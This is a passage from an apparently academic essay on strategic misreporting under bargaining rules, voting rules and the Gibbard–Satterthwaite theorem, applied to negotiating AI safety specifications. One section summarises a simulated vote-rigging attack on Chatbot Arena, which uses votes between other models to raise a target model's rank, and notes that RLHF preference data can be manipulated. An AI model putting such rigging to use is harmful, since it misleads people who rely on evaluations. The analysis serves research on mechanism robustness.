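### When everyone misreports

If one side can gain by lying, the other side will probably lie too. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) analyzes two parties dividing a single good under Nash's rule. Everybody knows that both want more of the good, and the rule accepts only reports of risk-averse or linear utilities. Reporting a linear utility is then a dominant strategy (best whatever the other party reports), and the outcome is an even split.

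For reports of the form $x^a$ and $(1-x)^b$, with $a$ and $b$ no greater than 1, North's share is $a/(a+b)$. This share always increases with $a$, so North claims the largest value allowed, $a = 1$. South claims $b = 1$ for the same reason.

An even split ignores what the parties need, although neither has to guess the other's strategy. Suppose North's true utility is $x^{0.1}$, so that a small allowance satisfies it almost completely. With honest reports, North would get one eleventh of the unit, worth 0.79 to it, and South would get ten elevenths. After North's lie, they split the unit evenly. North's utility rises to 0.93 while South's falls from 0.91 to 0.50, and the sum falls from 1.70 to 1.43. Nobody can learn about North's needs from these reports, because North claims the same utility whatever its true utility is.

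Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, shows that the dominant strategy disappears if the parties may report risk-loving utilities. In his model, a coin toss awards the whole good to one party if the reports no longer fit the shape that Nash's rule needs. Any division that each party truly likes at least as much as the coin toss can be an equilibrium. With its original utility $\sqrt{x}$, North could get any share from one quarter to one half.

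Within this range, the party that commits first has the advantage. If South commits to a report under which three quarters of the unit gives it only half of its maximum utility, North can do no better than accept the remaining quarter. Gómez also points out that the ban on risk-loving reports always favours the more cautious party, which has more room to lie. Here the ban sets the top of North's range at one half. An authority that runs the procedure can enforce the ban, but this would exclude some honest reports, such as one that gives a backup supply no value until it can power a whole operating theatre.

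Nash's rule limits the damage that an opponent's lie can do. When disagreement is worth 0, each of two parties is guaranteed at least half of the maximum utility it reports. Gómez traces this property to the economist Joel Sobel. An honest South therefore never gets less than half the unit, whatever risk-averse utility North invents. The plain sum gives no such guarantee, and under it the operator's lie took the hospital from 6 to 0.

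### Several goods, and several rules with one outcome

With more than one good to divide, the parties can also lie about which goods they prefer, and no strategy is dominant. Sobel (1981) proved in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* that the equilibrium outcomes of this misreporting game still include any allocation that would result if both parties had equal budgets and bought what they truly wanted at market-clearing prices. The result applies to two parties who must report risk-averse or linear utilities, under a class of bargaining rules that includes those of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky.

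Suppose North and South divide one unit of allowance for short interruptions and one unit for long ones. North's true utility is $s^{3/4}l^{1/4}$ and South's is $s^{1/4}l^{3/4}$, where $s$ and $l$ are each party's own shares of the short and long allowances. At equal prices and with equal budgets, North buys three quarters of the short allowance and one quarter of the long, and South buys the rest. Both prefer this to splitting each allowance equally.

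To reach this outcome by misreporting, both parties claim to value the two allowances equally and linearly. Nash's rule then gives each of them half of the combined total but doesn't determine how much of each allowance they get. In Sobel's game the parties also submit proposals for breaking such ties, which let them exchange what they want less for what they want more. Neither can do better with a different report. Because South claims to care only about its total allowance, it is guaranteed half of the combined total. North can therefore never get more than one unit in all, and it already has its favourite combination of that size.

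In this equilibrium the final allocation reflects which allowance each party prefers, but not how urgently either needs more allowance overall, since their budgets are equal by construction. Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, extended the result to the rescaled sum and to any number of parties. So the rescaled sum, Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can all lead to the same allocation once everybody misreports, although they often produce different allocations from honest reports. A committee that chooses between them for their ethical merits may be choosing between rules that produce the same allocation in practice. The allocations may still differ, since Gómez notes that Sobel's earlier paper also contains a plausible equilibrium in which the reports are not linear.

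### Misstating the best and worst cases

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get from any agreement that the other would still accept. In the original division between North and South, honest reports give North a share $x$ of 0.38, where $\sqrt{x} = 1-x$. Both then have 62% of their best attainable gain. If North claims a linear utility, a share of 0.38 appears to give it only 38% of its best, and the rule raises its share to one half. The misreport works by exaggerating the value of North's best attainable outcome relative to the offer on the table. North gains less from it than under Nash's rule only because its honest share is larger here.

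Overstating one's disagreement value is simpler. Suppose both operators have linear utilities, and North falsely claims that a breakdown would leave it with 0.2 rather than 0. Nash's rule then chooses North's share $x$ to maximise $(x-0.2)(1-x)$, which gives North 0.6 instead of 0.5, so it gains half the amount by which it exaggerated. If South makes the same claim, the split is even again. If their claims add up to more than 1, no agreement appears possible, and the two are in the same brinkmanship as stakeholders who inflate their thresholds.

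This lie doesn't affect a welfare sum, because the sum doesn't use the disagreement point. For the same reason, a welfare sum may select a policy that leaves somebody worse off than no agreement would. In a bargaining rule, the best protection is to choose a disagreement point that outsiders can observe, such as the control system now in use. That settles what would happen if bargaining failed, but the hospital can still overstate how well it copes with the current system.

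### One specification for everybody

All these theorems concern goods that the parties divide and use separately, but a safety specification applies to everyone at once. If the hospital gets a larger reserve, the residents get it too, whether or not they want to pay for it.

This doesn't change the mathematics when two parties have directly opposed interests. Suppose the specification sets a reserve level $r$ between 0 and 1, and the hospital always wants more while the operator always wants less. The hospital's share is $r$ and the operator's is $1-r$, so Crawford and Varian's result applies directly. Both parties claim linear utilities, and $r$ ends up at 1/2 regardless of how much reserve the hospital needs.

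The analogy weakens when somebody prefers an intermediate policy, as the residents prefer C, or when outsiders don't know how each party ranks the options. It also changes when an agreement involves risk. Suppose the same operator and hospital bargain under Nash's rule over lotteries between A, B and C. If they fail to agree, they keep the old control system, which is worth 1 to each. The residents have no say, but the result affects them. The table gives everyone's true expected value.

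| Reports | Selected lottery | Operator | Hospital | Residents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both honest | 83% C, 17% A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Operator claims 11.5 for A | 78% C, 22% A | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Operator claims 15 for A | 52% B, 48% A | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Hospital claims −4 for A | C for certain | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

A modest exaggeration helps the operator, but the claim of 15, which worked well under the plain sum, leaves everyone worse off, the residents most of all. It makes a gamble between A and B look better for both parties than the compromise, C, so the rule no longer selects C.

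The hospital gains by exaggerating its dread of A, which makes it look more risk-averse, whereas North gained by looking less risk-averse. Roth and Rothblum (1982) explain why in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*. If an agreement might leave a party worse off than a breakdown would, the party needs compensation for that risk, and a more fearful party needs more of it. Policy A is worth 0 to the hospital and the old system is worth 1, so any chance of A exposes it to this risk. Osborne modelled bargaining as a war of attrition between parties uncertain about each other, and also found that a party may want to look more risk-averse than it is.

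This case is probably closer to AI safety than the division of a fixed allowance is. A certified policy usually leaves some probability of an accident, and anyone who suffers that accident would have been better off under the old system. Stakeholders would then tend to overstate their fear of accidents and understate their fear of failing to agree. An authority can't correct for this by discounting everyone's stated caution by the same amount, because stakeholders exaggerate one fear and downplay the other. Nash's rule gives stakeholders a reason to misstate the differing risk tolerances that ARIA hoped bargaining rules could handle.

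*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) is the closest existing analysis of a shared outcome. In its model, the parties bargain over how much of a public good to produce and how to share its cost. Some of the equilibria are as good as Sobel's. They match Lindahl allocations, in which each party pays a personal price per unit and all parties want the same quantity at those prices. To guarantee this for every equilibrium with linear reports, Kıbrıs has to assume that each party would rather have some of both the public good and private wealth than go without one of them.

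Without that assumption, the guarantee fails even for two parties. In one of his counterexamples, each understates the value of the public good. Their reported values per unit add up to less than the cost of a unit, so the rule produces none, although they could do better by producing some. Neither can gain by changing only their own report. Even the favourable result depends on private wealth that the parties can use to share costs. Stakeholders who settle a specification without payments have nothing comparable to trade, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the outcome of their misreports.

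## Evidence on whether people misreport

A stakeholder who could gain by lying may still tell the truth, because they do not see the opportunity or do not want to take it. The best evidence on this comes from elections, laboratory experiments and university admissions. None of these closely resembles a negotiation over a safety specification, so the conditions that affect how often people misreport are more useful here than the exact rates.

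### Elections

In a first-past-the-post election, a voter whose favourite candidate has no chance can usually do better by backing the more tolerable front-runner. Political scientists call this strategic voting, and it is hard to measure because ballots do not show which candidate a voter prefers. Any single set of results is consistent with every vote being sincere.

*On the Extent of Strategic Voting* (Spenkuch, 2013) avoids this problem by using German elections, where everyone casts two votes at once. The list vote goes to a party and largely determines its share of seats in parliament, so voters have little reason to misstate it. The candidate vote counts only within a district, where the candidate with the most votes wins. Suppose a party's candidate cannot win. In a precinct where the party's list vote is ten percentage points higher, the candidate's vote would be about ten points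 higher if all the party's supporters voted sincerely, and no higher if they all voted strategically. The results for 2005 and 2009 lie in between, and imply that about 35% of voters abandon a favourite who cannot win. They did so more often when they had a tolerable alternative and when they saw the election as critical, which suggests that they were trying to affect the result.

Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, reached a similar figure from surveys. They took 24,923 respondents from the British Election Study for the general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015, who had rated the parties from 0 to 10. They then estimated how likely each pair of parties was to tie in each respondent's constituency, and calculated what an insincere vote would have been worth:

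$$\tau = \max_{j>1}\; p(j)\cdot u \;-\; p(1)\cdot u.$$

Here $u$ lists the voter's ratings of the candidates, $p(j)$ lists each candidate's chance of winning if the voter votes for candidate $j$, and candidate 1 is the voter's favourite. If $\tau$ is positive, the voter can expect a better result from the best insincere vote than from an honest one.

| | Honest vote at least as good | Insincere vote better |
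| --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 16,857 | 8,066 |
| Cast the best insincere vote | 586 (3.5%) | 3,124 (38.7%) |

Most people who stood to gain by misreporting still voted honestly, but a large minority (38.7%) did not, and the share who misreported rose to around half where the incentive was strongest. Spenkuch warns that people's accounts of how they voted are unreliable, and that estimates can differ by a factor of seven depending on the survey's design. His own estimate uses official counts and is close to the British one, which is somewhat reassuring.

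Other figures are much higher or lower, mostly because they measure different things. The 3,124 useful misreports in the British data are only about one in eight of all respondents, since most people had nothing to gain from misreporting. In *Inferring Strategic Voting* (2013), Kawai and Watanabe classed between 63% and 85% of Japanese voters as strategic, but estimated that only 1.4% to 4.2% of these voted against their favourite. The rest would presumably have done so if they had stood to gain. For a specification, the share among those who stand to gain is more useful, because the rules for combining reports often give at least one stakeholder something to gain from misreporting.

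Insincere votes are not always calculated, either. The 586 respondents in the table's left-hand column would have done at least as well by voting honestly. They may have misjudged the race or wanted to send a message, or the ratings may have misrepresented their preferences. Meffert et al. (2011) found in an experiment that strategic reasoning explained only a small number of insincere votes, and they criticise the common practice of counting every insincere voter as strategic. *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (Spenkuch, 2018) concludes from further tests on German data that voters don't fall neatly into sincere and strategic types; the same person may vote honestly in one election and strategically in the next.

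Some voters stay honest even when it leads to a result they like less. *Expressive voting and its cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2018) studies French runoffs, in which a third candidate joins the top two if enough of the electorate backed them in the first round. Many voters stick with the third candidate instead of choosing between the leaders. This mostly hurts whichever leader is ideologically closer to the third candidate, and in a fifth of the races it makes that leader lose.

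Some groups are also more willing to misreport than others. Eggers and Vivyan found that older voters respond more to strategic incentives than younger ones, and richer voters more than poorer ones, while education makes little difference. These gaps are smaller than the gaps in turnout, but they favour the same people. If stakeholders differ in the same way, a manipulable rule would mainly harm those who already have less influence.

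### Misreporting where it cannot help

People also misreport under rules that give them no reason to. One such rule is the pivotal mechanism, which the economist Edward Clarke proposed for decisions on public projects. Participants report what a project is worth to them, and it goes ahead if the reported values add up to at least its cost. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the loss that the change causes the others.

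*The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of why honesty is best under this rule. A project costs 20, split evenly, and is worth 9 to the first person and 13 to the second. If both report honestly, the project goes ahead and the first person loses 1, paying 10 for something worth 9. That person could stop the project by reporting less than 7, but would then owe a tax of 3, the net benefit the second person would lose. The honest report is therefore better, but participants might not see this because any report of 7 or more would give the first person the same result.

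Mori and Kawagoe (2001) attribute people's confusion to this last feature. In any particular situation, some untrue reports do as well as the truth, so people have to understand the whole payoff structure to see that only the truthful report is always safe. Their experiment supports this explanation. According to Homma and colleagues, 16% of bids were truthful when subjects received only an explanation of the rule, and 47% when they also received payoff tables.

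Results were worse in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods* (Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac, 2000), which tested the mechanism in groups of five and ten whose members each knew only their own value. Fewer than 10% of bids were truthful. Attiyeh and colleagues report that the failure was much more expensive than they had expected, and they could not explain why.

In a 2006 experiment, Healy got better results from a related mechanism in which groups of five chose the amount of a public good instead of accepting or rejecting a fixed project. About half of decisions were truthful. Subjects behaved roughly as if they were choosing the best response to the others' decisions in the last few rounds. People who behave this way can learn to be honest without understanding why a rule rewards honesty, but only if lying has recently left them worse off.

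Some truthful rules may work better than others because many of them have additional equilibria in which people lie and nobody can gain by changing only their own report. *Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2006) compared the pivotal mechanism with a rule that has no bad equilibria of this kind. Subjects chose the truthful strategy significantly more often under the second rule.

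Simply telling people that honesty is best also helps. In *A strategy-proof mechanism should be announced to be strategy-proof*, Masuda, Sakai and colleagues (2019) ran a strategyproof auction, the Vickrey auction for several identical items. The truth-telling rate was 20% without this advice and 47% with it. They also ran similar experiments with an auction in which winners pay their own bids and honesty is not the best strategy, which ruled out obedience to the experimenter as the explanation.

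Some people misreport even when a career is at stake, rather than the small sums used in laboratory experiments. Israeli graduate programmes in psychology select students with a version of deferred acceptance, a matching procedure strategyproof for applicants. Applicants rank each programme separately with and without funding. The organisers stressed in numerous ways that honesty was best, and applicants had plenty of time to learn the rules. Still, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2016), in *Strategic behavior in a strategy proof environment*, found that about 19% of applicants either ranked an unfunded place above a funded place in the same programme or listed only the unfunded one. The published version, *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, describes this as direct field evidence of misrepresentation, since hardly anyone would rather go without the money.

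Hungarian university applicants make the same kind of mistake. In *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023) found that 11% gave up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these choices changed the result, at an average cost of $6,600, so only one or two applicants in a hundred lost anything. In a follow-up, *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism*, Shorrer and Sóvágó (2024) found that applicants made the mistake more often when places with a waiver were harder to get, and so when they had less to lose by it.

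These applicants may believe that asking for less makes a programme more likely to take them. If so, they are misreporting under a rule that lets no one gain by it. A strategyproof procedure for AI specifications would face the same problem, because a hospital used to bargaining with regulators might inflate its figures out of habit. The evidence suggests that clear advice would reduce misreporting but not eliminate it.

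### Organised interests

Most stakeholders in a specification would be organisations, which may behave very differently from students or voters. The nearest parallel is probably an industry telling a regulator what a proposed rule would cost. The industry has an obvious reason to exaggerate, and in principle anyone can compare its forecast with what firms later spent.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared forecast and actual costs for 28 rules in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000). Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 of the rules and too low for only 3. Total cost depends on both the cost per unit, such as a ton of pollution removed, and the number of units, so a high forecast of the total doesn't necessarily mean that the unit cost was exaggerated. For the rules of the two main American agencies in the sample, which regulate the environment and workplace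 safety, unit-cost forecasts were often accurate. When they were wrong, they were too low about as often as too high.

Forecasts of total cost were often too high because the rule changed less than the forecasters had expected. Either they had misjudged how much pollution there was to begin with, or some firms had not complied. Both problems reduce the rule's benefits as well as its costs. Forecasts of unit cost were consistently too high only for rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable permits. Unexpected innovation appears to have been an important cause of those overestimates.

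An industry that inflated its figures would most likely inflate the unit costs, so this is weak evidence of lying. It doesn't show that the firms were honest either, because the agencies made most of the forecasts themselves, and officials may already have discounted what firms told them. A more direct test would compare forecasts of the same cost by parties with opposite interests, such as a manufacturer and the supplier of equipment the rule would force it to buy.

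Organised misreporting is easier to prove when it involves inventing people. When the US Federal Communications Commission consulted the public in 2017 on repealing its net neutrality rules, it received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's report *Fake Comments* (2021) concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million, and one student who opposed the repeal submitted 7.7 million. The investigators found no evidence that the companies knew their contractors were fabricating comments, which suggests that an organisation can misreport on a huge scale without anyone in charge deciding to lie. Under a rule like Dong and colleagues', where a group's veto power depends on its size, inventing supporters would increase that power.

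### Votes and ratings that shape AI systems

AI developers already collect human preferences on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the developer trains the AI system to score well. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that under idealised conditions the reward model ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. An answer's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative.

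The Borda count is easy to manipulate. A person who wants answer Y to beat its rival Z can lower Z's score by claiming that a poor answer is better than Z, while telling the truth about Y. Paid annotators usually have little to gain from this, since they don't care much which answer wins. A company or a political group whose supporters supplied feedback would care more.

Public leaderboards offer larger rewards, since a high ranking is good publicity for a developer. On Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes. Voting only when the target model appears is slow, because it appears in about 1% of contests. But all the ratings are linked, so votes between other models can also raise the target's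 rank, and a few hundred rigged votes were enough to do so. The simulation shows that the attack is possible, but not whether anyone has used it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents that a few developers on the same site privately tested many versions of a model and could withdraw the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Even if every vote is honest, the published ranking misleads because the developer chooses which result to show. A stakeholder could similarly skew a specification by commissioning several risk assessments and submitting the most convenient one.

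These cases show that people and companies exploit, or could easily exploit, procedures for collecting preferences about AI, though none of the cases concerns a formal safety specification. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems of mechanisms learned from data. It also explains why simulations can make such a mechanism look more truthful than it is. Designers often train the mechanism against a program that searches for profitable lies, and a program that searches badly will miss lies that a better search would find.

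### Reasons not to worry

A single report rarely matters, which makes each lie less harmful but does not keep people honest. Elections are an example. In the very close contest for Oxford West and Abingdon in 2010, Eggers and Vivyan put the chance of a tie between the two leading candidates at about 8 in 100,000. Even a voter who rated one of them 10 and the other 0 could expect to gain only about 0.0008 points on the ten-point scale by abandoning a favourite who had no realistic chance. No respondent in any of the three elections had much more to gain than that. Yet many of them voted strategically, probably because they also had almost nothing to lose by it.

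People's ignorance of the rule might be a better safeguard against misreporting, since a useful lie often requires knowing how the reports are combined and what others will say. But people can misreport well without working out the best lie themselves. Eggers and Vivyan point out that a strategic vote has the same effect whether the voter calculated it, followed a rule of thumb or took a friend's advice. A trade association could similarly advise its members on how to answer a questionnaire.

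A more promising argument is that many people dislike lying. *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem* reports an experiment on a political reform that one party can hold up to extract a better deal, much as a hospital might hold up a grid policy. Economists usually assume that such a party will lie whenever lying benefits it, so they recommend a rule that removes the incentive to lie but gives up some efficiency. The experiment suggests that in some settings a rule that would be fully efficient with honest answers can do better, because enough people tell the truth even when they could gain by lying. The framing of the question also matters. This gives some support to the idea that face-to-face deliberation, of the kind ARIA wanted for specifications, makes people more candid.

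The final defence is that misreporting may do little harm. Spenkuch estimates that about one German district in ten would have elected a different candidate if everyone had voted sincerely in 2005 and 2009, but these changes would have partly cancelled out, so parties' seat totals would have changed only modestly. The French voters whom Pons and Tricaud studied might have been happier with the result if more of them had voted strategically.

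Dowding and van Hees go further in *In Praise of Manipulation* (2008), arguing that democrats should not worry about manipulation at all. They reject the objection that manipulation is wrong because it is insincere. They accept that it can obscure how a decision came about, but think this lack of transparency is often a virtue in a democracy. Their argument helps correct the assumption that any lie makes the outcome worse. When the residents in the grid example falsely objected to policy A, social welfare rose from 11 to 15.

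### A few stakeholders and one specification

Most of these defences weaken when three well-resourced organisations negotiate one specification. Lying under the plain welfare sum raised the operator's value from 4 to 10, while the best-placed British voter could expect to gain less than a thousandth of a point. With that much to gain, it is worth paying somebody to find the right lie. The Hungarian results suggest that people make fewer careless mistakes when more is at stake, so the misreports that remain should also be more skilful.

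Ignorance will not keep the parties honest for long either, because a legitimate public process has to publish its rule and the parties will often know one another's positions from years of dealings. Advice raised the truth-telling rate in Masuda and colleagues' auction because honesty was in the bidders' interest. Under a rule that rewards exaggeration, equally good advice would presumably produce more exaggeration. A very complicated procedure may still discourage misreporting because a useful lie is hard to compute.

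Errors are also less likely to cancel out in a specification, because it is a single decision. Germany elects representatives in 299 districts, so a party's loss in one can offset its gain in another. Dowding and van Hees's defence fits specifications poorly as well. Voters mainly need a result they can accept, but engineers will use the reports to decide how much reserve capacity to build, and the verifier will then prove that a policy meets whatever limits the process produced. It is a defect if the reports obscure what the hospital really needs, even if that helps the parties agree.

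Dislike of lying is the defence most likely to survive, but it is hard to say how much of it an organisation retains. A hospital engineer who is asked how long the generators last may well be uncomfortable giving a false number. But a negotiator who calls ten hours of reserve "essential" may not feel that this is a lie, and the board that approved the position may never have heard the engineer's estimate. If so, it would help to question the people who know the facts separately from those who negotiate.

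Misreporting would still be a problem if organisations were as honest as British voters. Under the plain sum, both the operator and the hospital can gain by lying. If each independently did so 38.7% of the time, at least one would lie in about 62% of negotiations, and one lie is enough to replace policy C with a policy worth less to the group.

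## What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Thresholds, vetoes, bargaining rules and welfare sums all reward some lies. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that when three or more policies can win, the only rule that rewards no lies is to let one stakeholder decide. However, the theorem has conditions that a safety specification does not always meet.

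### The theorem and an example

Suppose each stakeholder reports a ranking of the policies, without ties. The theorem applies to a rule for combining these rankings if:

- stakeholders may report any ranking
- the rule always selects exactly one policy and never uses chance
- at least three policies can win, each under some combination of rankings.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states that such a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed stakeholder's favourite always wins. A dictatorship is clearly strategyproof, because the dictator gets its favourite by naming it and nobody else's report affects the outcome.

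The Borda count satisfies all three conditions and is not a dictatorship, so somebody must sometimes gain by lying. With three policies, each stakeholder gives two points to its favourite, one to its second choice and none to its last. Honest rankings in the grid example give:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator (A, C, B) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hospital (B, C, A) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Residents (C, B, A) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
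| **Total** | **2** | **3** | **4** |

C wins. But if the hospital reports B, A, C, all three policies get 3 points. If ties go to the stricter policy, B wins. The hospital's value rises from 6 to 9, and social welfare falls from 15 to 11.

A different tie-break would prevent this lie but allow another. If ties went to the cheapest policy, the hospital's lie would produce A, its worst outcome. But if the residents' second choice were A instead of B, the operator could misreport its ranking as A, B, C, create the same three-way tie, and get A.

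### Why only a dictator remains

The proof starts by deriving two properties from strategyproofness. The first is monotonicity: if C wins and a stakeholder then changes its ranking without moving any policy from below C to above it, C must still win. Suppose B won instead. If the stakeholder's old ranking put B above C, the stakeholder would have gained by submitting the new ranking. If the old ranking put C above B, the new one does too, and a stakeholder with the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one.

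The second property is unanimity, which means a policy wins if everyone ranks it first. Because A can win, some combination of rankings selects it. Moving A to the top of every ranking puts no other policy above it, so A still wins, even if the stakeholders then reorder the other policies. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) uses the same two steps.

It follows that C can never win if everyone prefers A to C. If C did win, it would still win after A was moved to the top of every ranking, because the move puts no new option above C. But unanimity requires A to win when everyone ranks it first.

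The last step is to find the dictator. Suppose there are only two stakeholders, an operator who ranks the options A, B, C and a hospital that ranks them B, A, C. Both prefer A to C, so C cannot win. Suppose A wins; if B wins, the same argument works with the roles exchanged. Now suppose the hospital reports B, C, A instead. C still cannot win, because both rank B above C. B cannot win either, because the hospital would then have gained by misreporting. So A wins even though the hospital ranks it last, and by monotonicity A wins whenever the operator ranks it first.

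We can call the operator "decisive" for A. The same argument shows that, for any two policies X and Y, either the operator is decisive for X or the hospital is decisive for Y. The hospital cannot be decisive for B or C, because if it ranked that policy first while the operator ranked A first, both policies would have to be chosen. Applying the argument to B and C, in both orders, makes the operator decisive for B and C too, so the operator always gets its favourite policy.

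With only two policies, this last step fails, because the operator and the hospital could both be decisive for A under a rule that selects A if either of them wants it.

With more stakeholders, the proof uses decisive groups. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) defines a group as decisive if a policy wins whenever all the group's members rank it first. The group of all stakeholders is decisive by unanimity. If a decisive group splits in two, one of the parts is also decisive, so repeated splitting ends with a single decisive stakeholder.

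### Yes-or-no decisions and separate decisions

Certifying or rejecting a single policy has only two outcomes, so the theorem does not apply. Under majority vote, or any other fixed quota, a false vote can only help the outcome the voter likes less. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, add that a majority vote between two options also maximises welfare if each voter's preferred option is valued at 1 and the other at 0. Without this scaling, a majority vote may not maximise welfare, since a majority would choose C over A even if A were worth 20 to the operator.

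The exception no longer holds if a rejection leads to a new proposal. Choo and colleagues' procedure asks only yes-or-no questions, but it can end in many lotteries, so a respondent can gain by falsely answering "no". Dong and colleagues' veto rules return a set of policies, and the theorem covers only rules that select one. But once the grid authority picks the cheapest policy in the set, the procedure as a whole selects one policy out of three, so the theorem applies to it.

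Some rankings may also be implausible. If the three grid policies are ordered by reserve size, C is in the middle, and no stakeholder in the example honestly ranks it last, though the hospital does so when it lies. An authority that knew nobody could honestly rank the middle policy last could reject the hospital's report, and median rules use this kind of knowledge. But the hospital might have a good reason to rank C last, for example if C shares its reserve with a neighbouring region over a line that the hospital's engineers distrust.

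Another way to avoid the theorem's result is to divide one large choice into many small ones. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) model an AI system that repeatedly chooses between two actions, and assume that each person's utilities from these choices add up. People can then vote on each choice separately. Each vote has two outcomes, and its result doesn't affect what anyone wants from the others, so voting honestly is always each person's best strategy.

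A safety specification would rarely divide so neatly into separate votes. Suppose two cost savings each win a majority, but the verifier can certify a policy that includes only one of them. The authority can't carry out both votes, and its way of choosing between them may give people a new reason to vote strategically.

### Specifications with two or more continuous limits

Many specifications would set numerical limits instead of choosing from a menu. For a single limit, such as the size of the reserve, it is often reasonable to assume convex preferences, which means that a level between two others is never worse than both. Each stakeholder then has an ideal level and likes a level less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. Under this assumption, taking the median of the reported ideals is strategyproof and needs no dictator.

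In 1991, the economist Lin Zhou proved that assuming convex preferences is not enough to avoid dictatorship when a specification has two or more continuous limits. He let stakeholders have any quadratic utility function with a single ideal point, which is a narrow class of convex preferences, and showed that every strategyproof rule is still a dictatorship if the possible outcomes vary in at least two dimensions.

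The difficulty comes from interactions between the limits. Suppose the specification sets a reserve level and a repair speed, both between 0 and 1, and a rule sets each to the middle request. The operator asks for 0 on both. The residents ask for no reserve but the fastest repairs, 1. The hospital's ideal is 0.5 on both, and if it reports this honestly, it gets no reserve and a repair speed of 0.5. Without a reserve, however, the hospital needs faster repairs and would prefer 0.9, which it can get by asking for 0.9.

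If every stakeholder valued each limit independently of the other, the rule would be strategyproof. Border and Jordan showed that even very slight interactions between the limits bring back the impossibility. Safety limits often substitute for one another, as reserve capacity and fast repairs do here, so the exception probably won't apply to a specification with several limits.

### Numerical reports

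Stakeholders can't avoid the theorem by stating how much they value each policy. Gibbard's 1973 version covers any procedure that doesn't involve chance, including those that use scores, bids in points or rounds of negotiation. Unless the procedure has a dictator or at most two possible outcomes, someone's best action will sometimes depend on what the others do.

When everyone else's reports are fixed, the hospital can choose from a list of policies by varying its own report. Under a strategyproof rule, an honest report must get the hospital the best policy on this list, because otherwise it would submit the report that produced that policy. Wojtowicz and colleagues build on this principle, which they trace to Barberà and Peleg. The best policy on the list depends only on the hospital's ranking, so it makes no difference whether the hospital values B at 9 or at 900 if the ranking stays the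 same. The rule might as well ask for rankings, so the theorem applies. Payments would change this by attaching a price to each policy on the list.

### Lotteries

The theorem also assumes that the rule doesn't use chance. In 1977, Gibbard proved that allowing chance helps only a little. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen restate his result: every strategyproof lottery rule based on rankings is a random mixture of two kinds of rule. A unilateral rule depends on one stakeholder's report, and a duple rule can select only two policies. Here are three such mixtures applied to the grid:

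| Rule | A | B | C | Expected welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourite of a random stakeholder | 33% | 33% | 33% | 12.3 |
| Either of a random stakeholder's top two, by coin toss | 17% | 33% | 50% | 13.0 |
| Majority vote between two random policies | 0% | 33% | 67% | 13.7 |

All three rules make honesty the best strategy, but none matches the 15 from selecting C for certain. The last two do better than the first in this case, but they can ignore a consensus. If everyone ranked A first, the coin toss would still select another policy half the time, and the random vote a third of the time. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) notes that Gibbard's result implies that the only strategyproof lottery rules that never select a policy everyone likes less than another are random dictatorships, like the first rule in the table.

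Aanund Hylland extended this conclusion in 1980 to rules in which stakeholders report numerical utilities. Any lottery rule that is strategyproof and always selects a unanimous first choice must be a random dictatorship, however detailed those reports are.

Numbers can matter if the rule may sometimes ignore a consensus. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen discuss a lottery by Feige and Tennenholtz for three policies. It draws one stakeholder at random and asks for the rescaled value of their second choice, from 0 to 1. If the answer is $\alpha$, the stakeholder's first, second and third choices win with probabilities

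$$\frac{4-\alpha^2}{6},\qquad \frac{1+2\alpha}{6},\qquad \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{6}.$$

The operator values C at 0.4 on this scale, so it would get A with 64% probability, C with 30% and B with 6%. If it reported $a$ instead, its expected value would be $[4-a^2+0.4(1+2a)]/6$, which is highest at $a = 0.4$. A higher report raises the probability of C and lowers that of A, and the rule balances these changes so that the operator does best by reporting its true value. But even an option that everyone ranks first wins with at most two-thirds probability.

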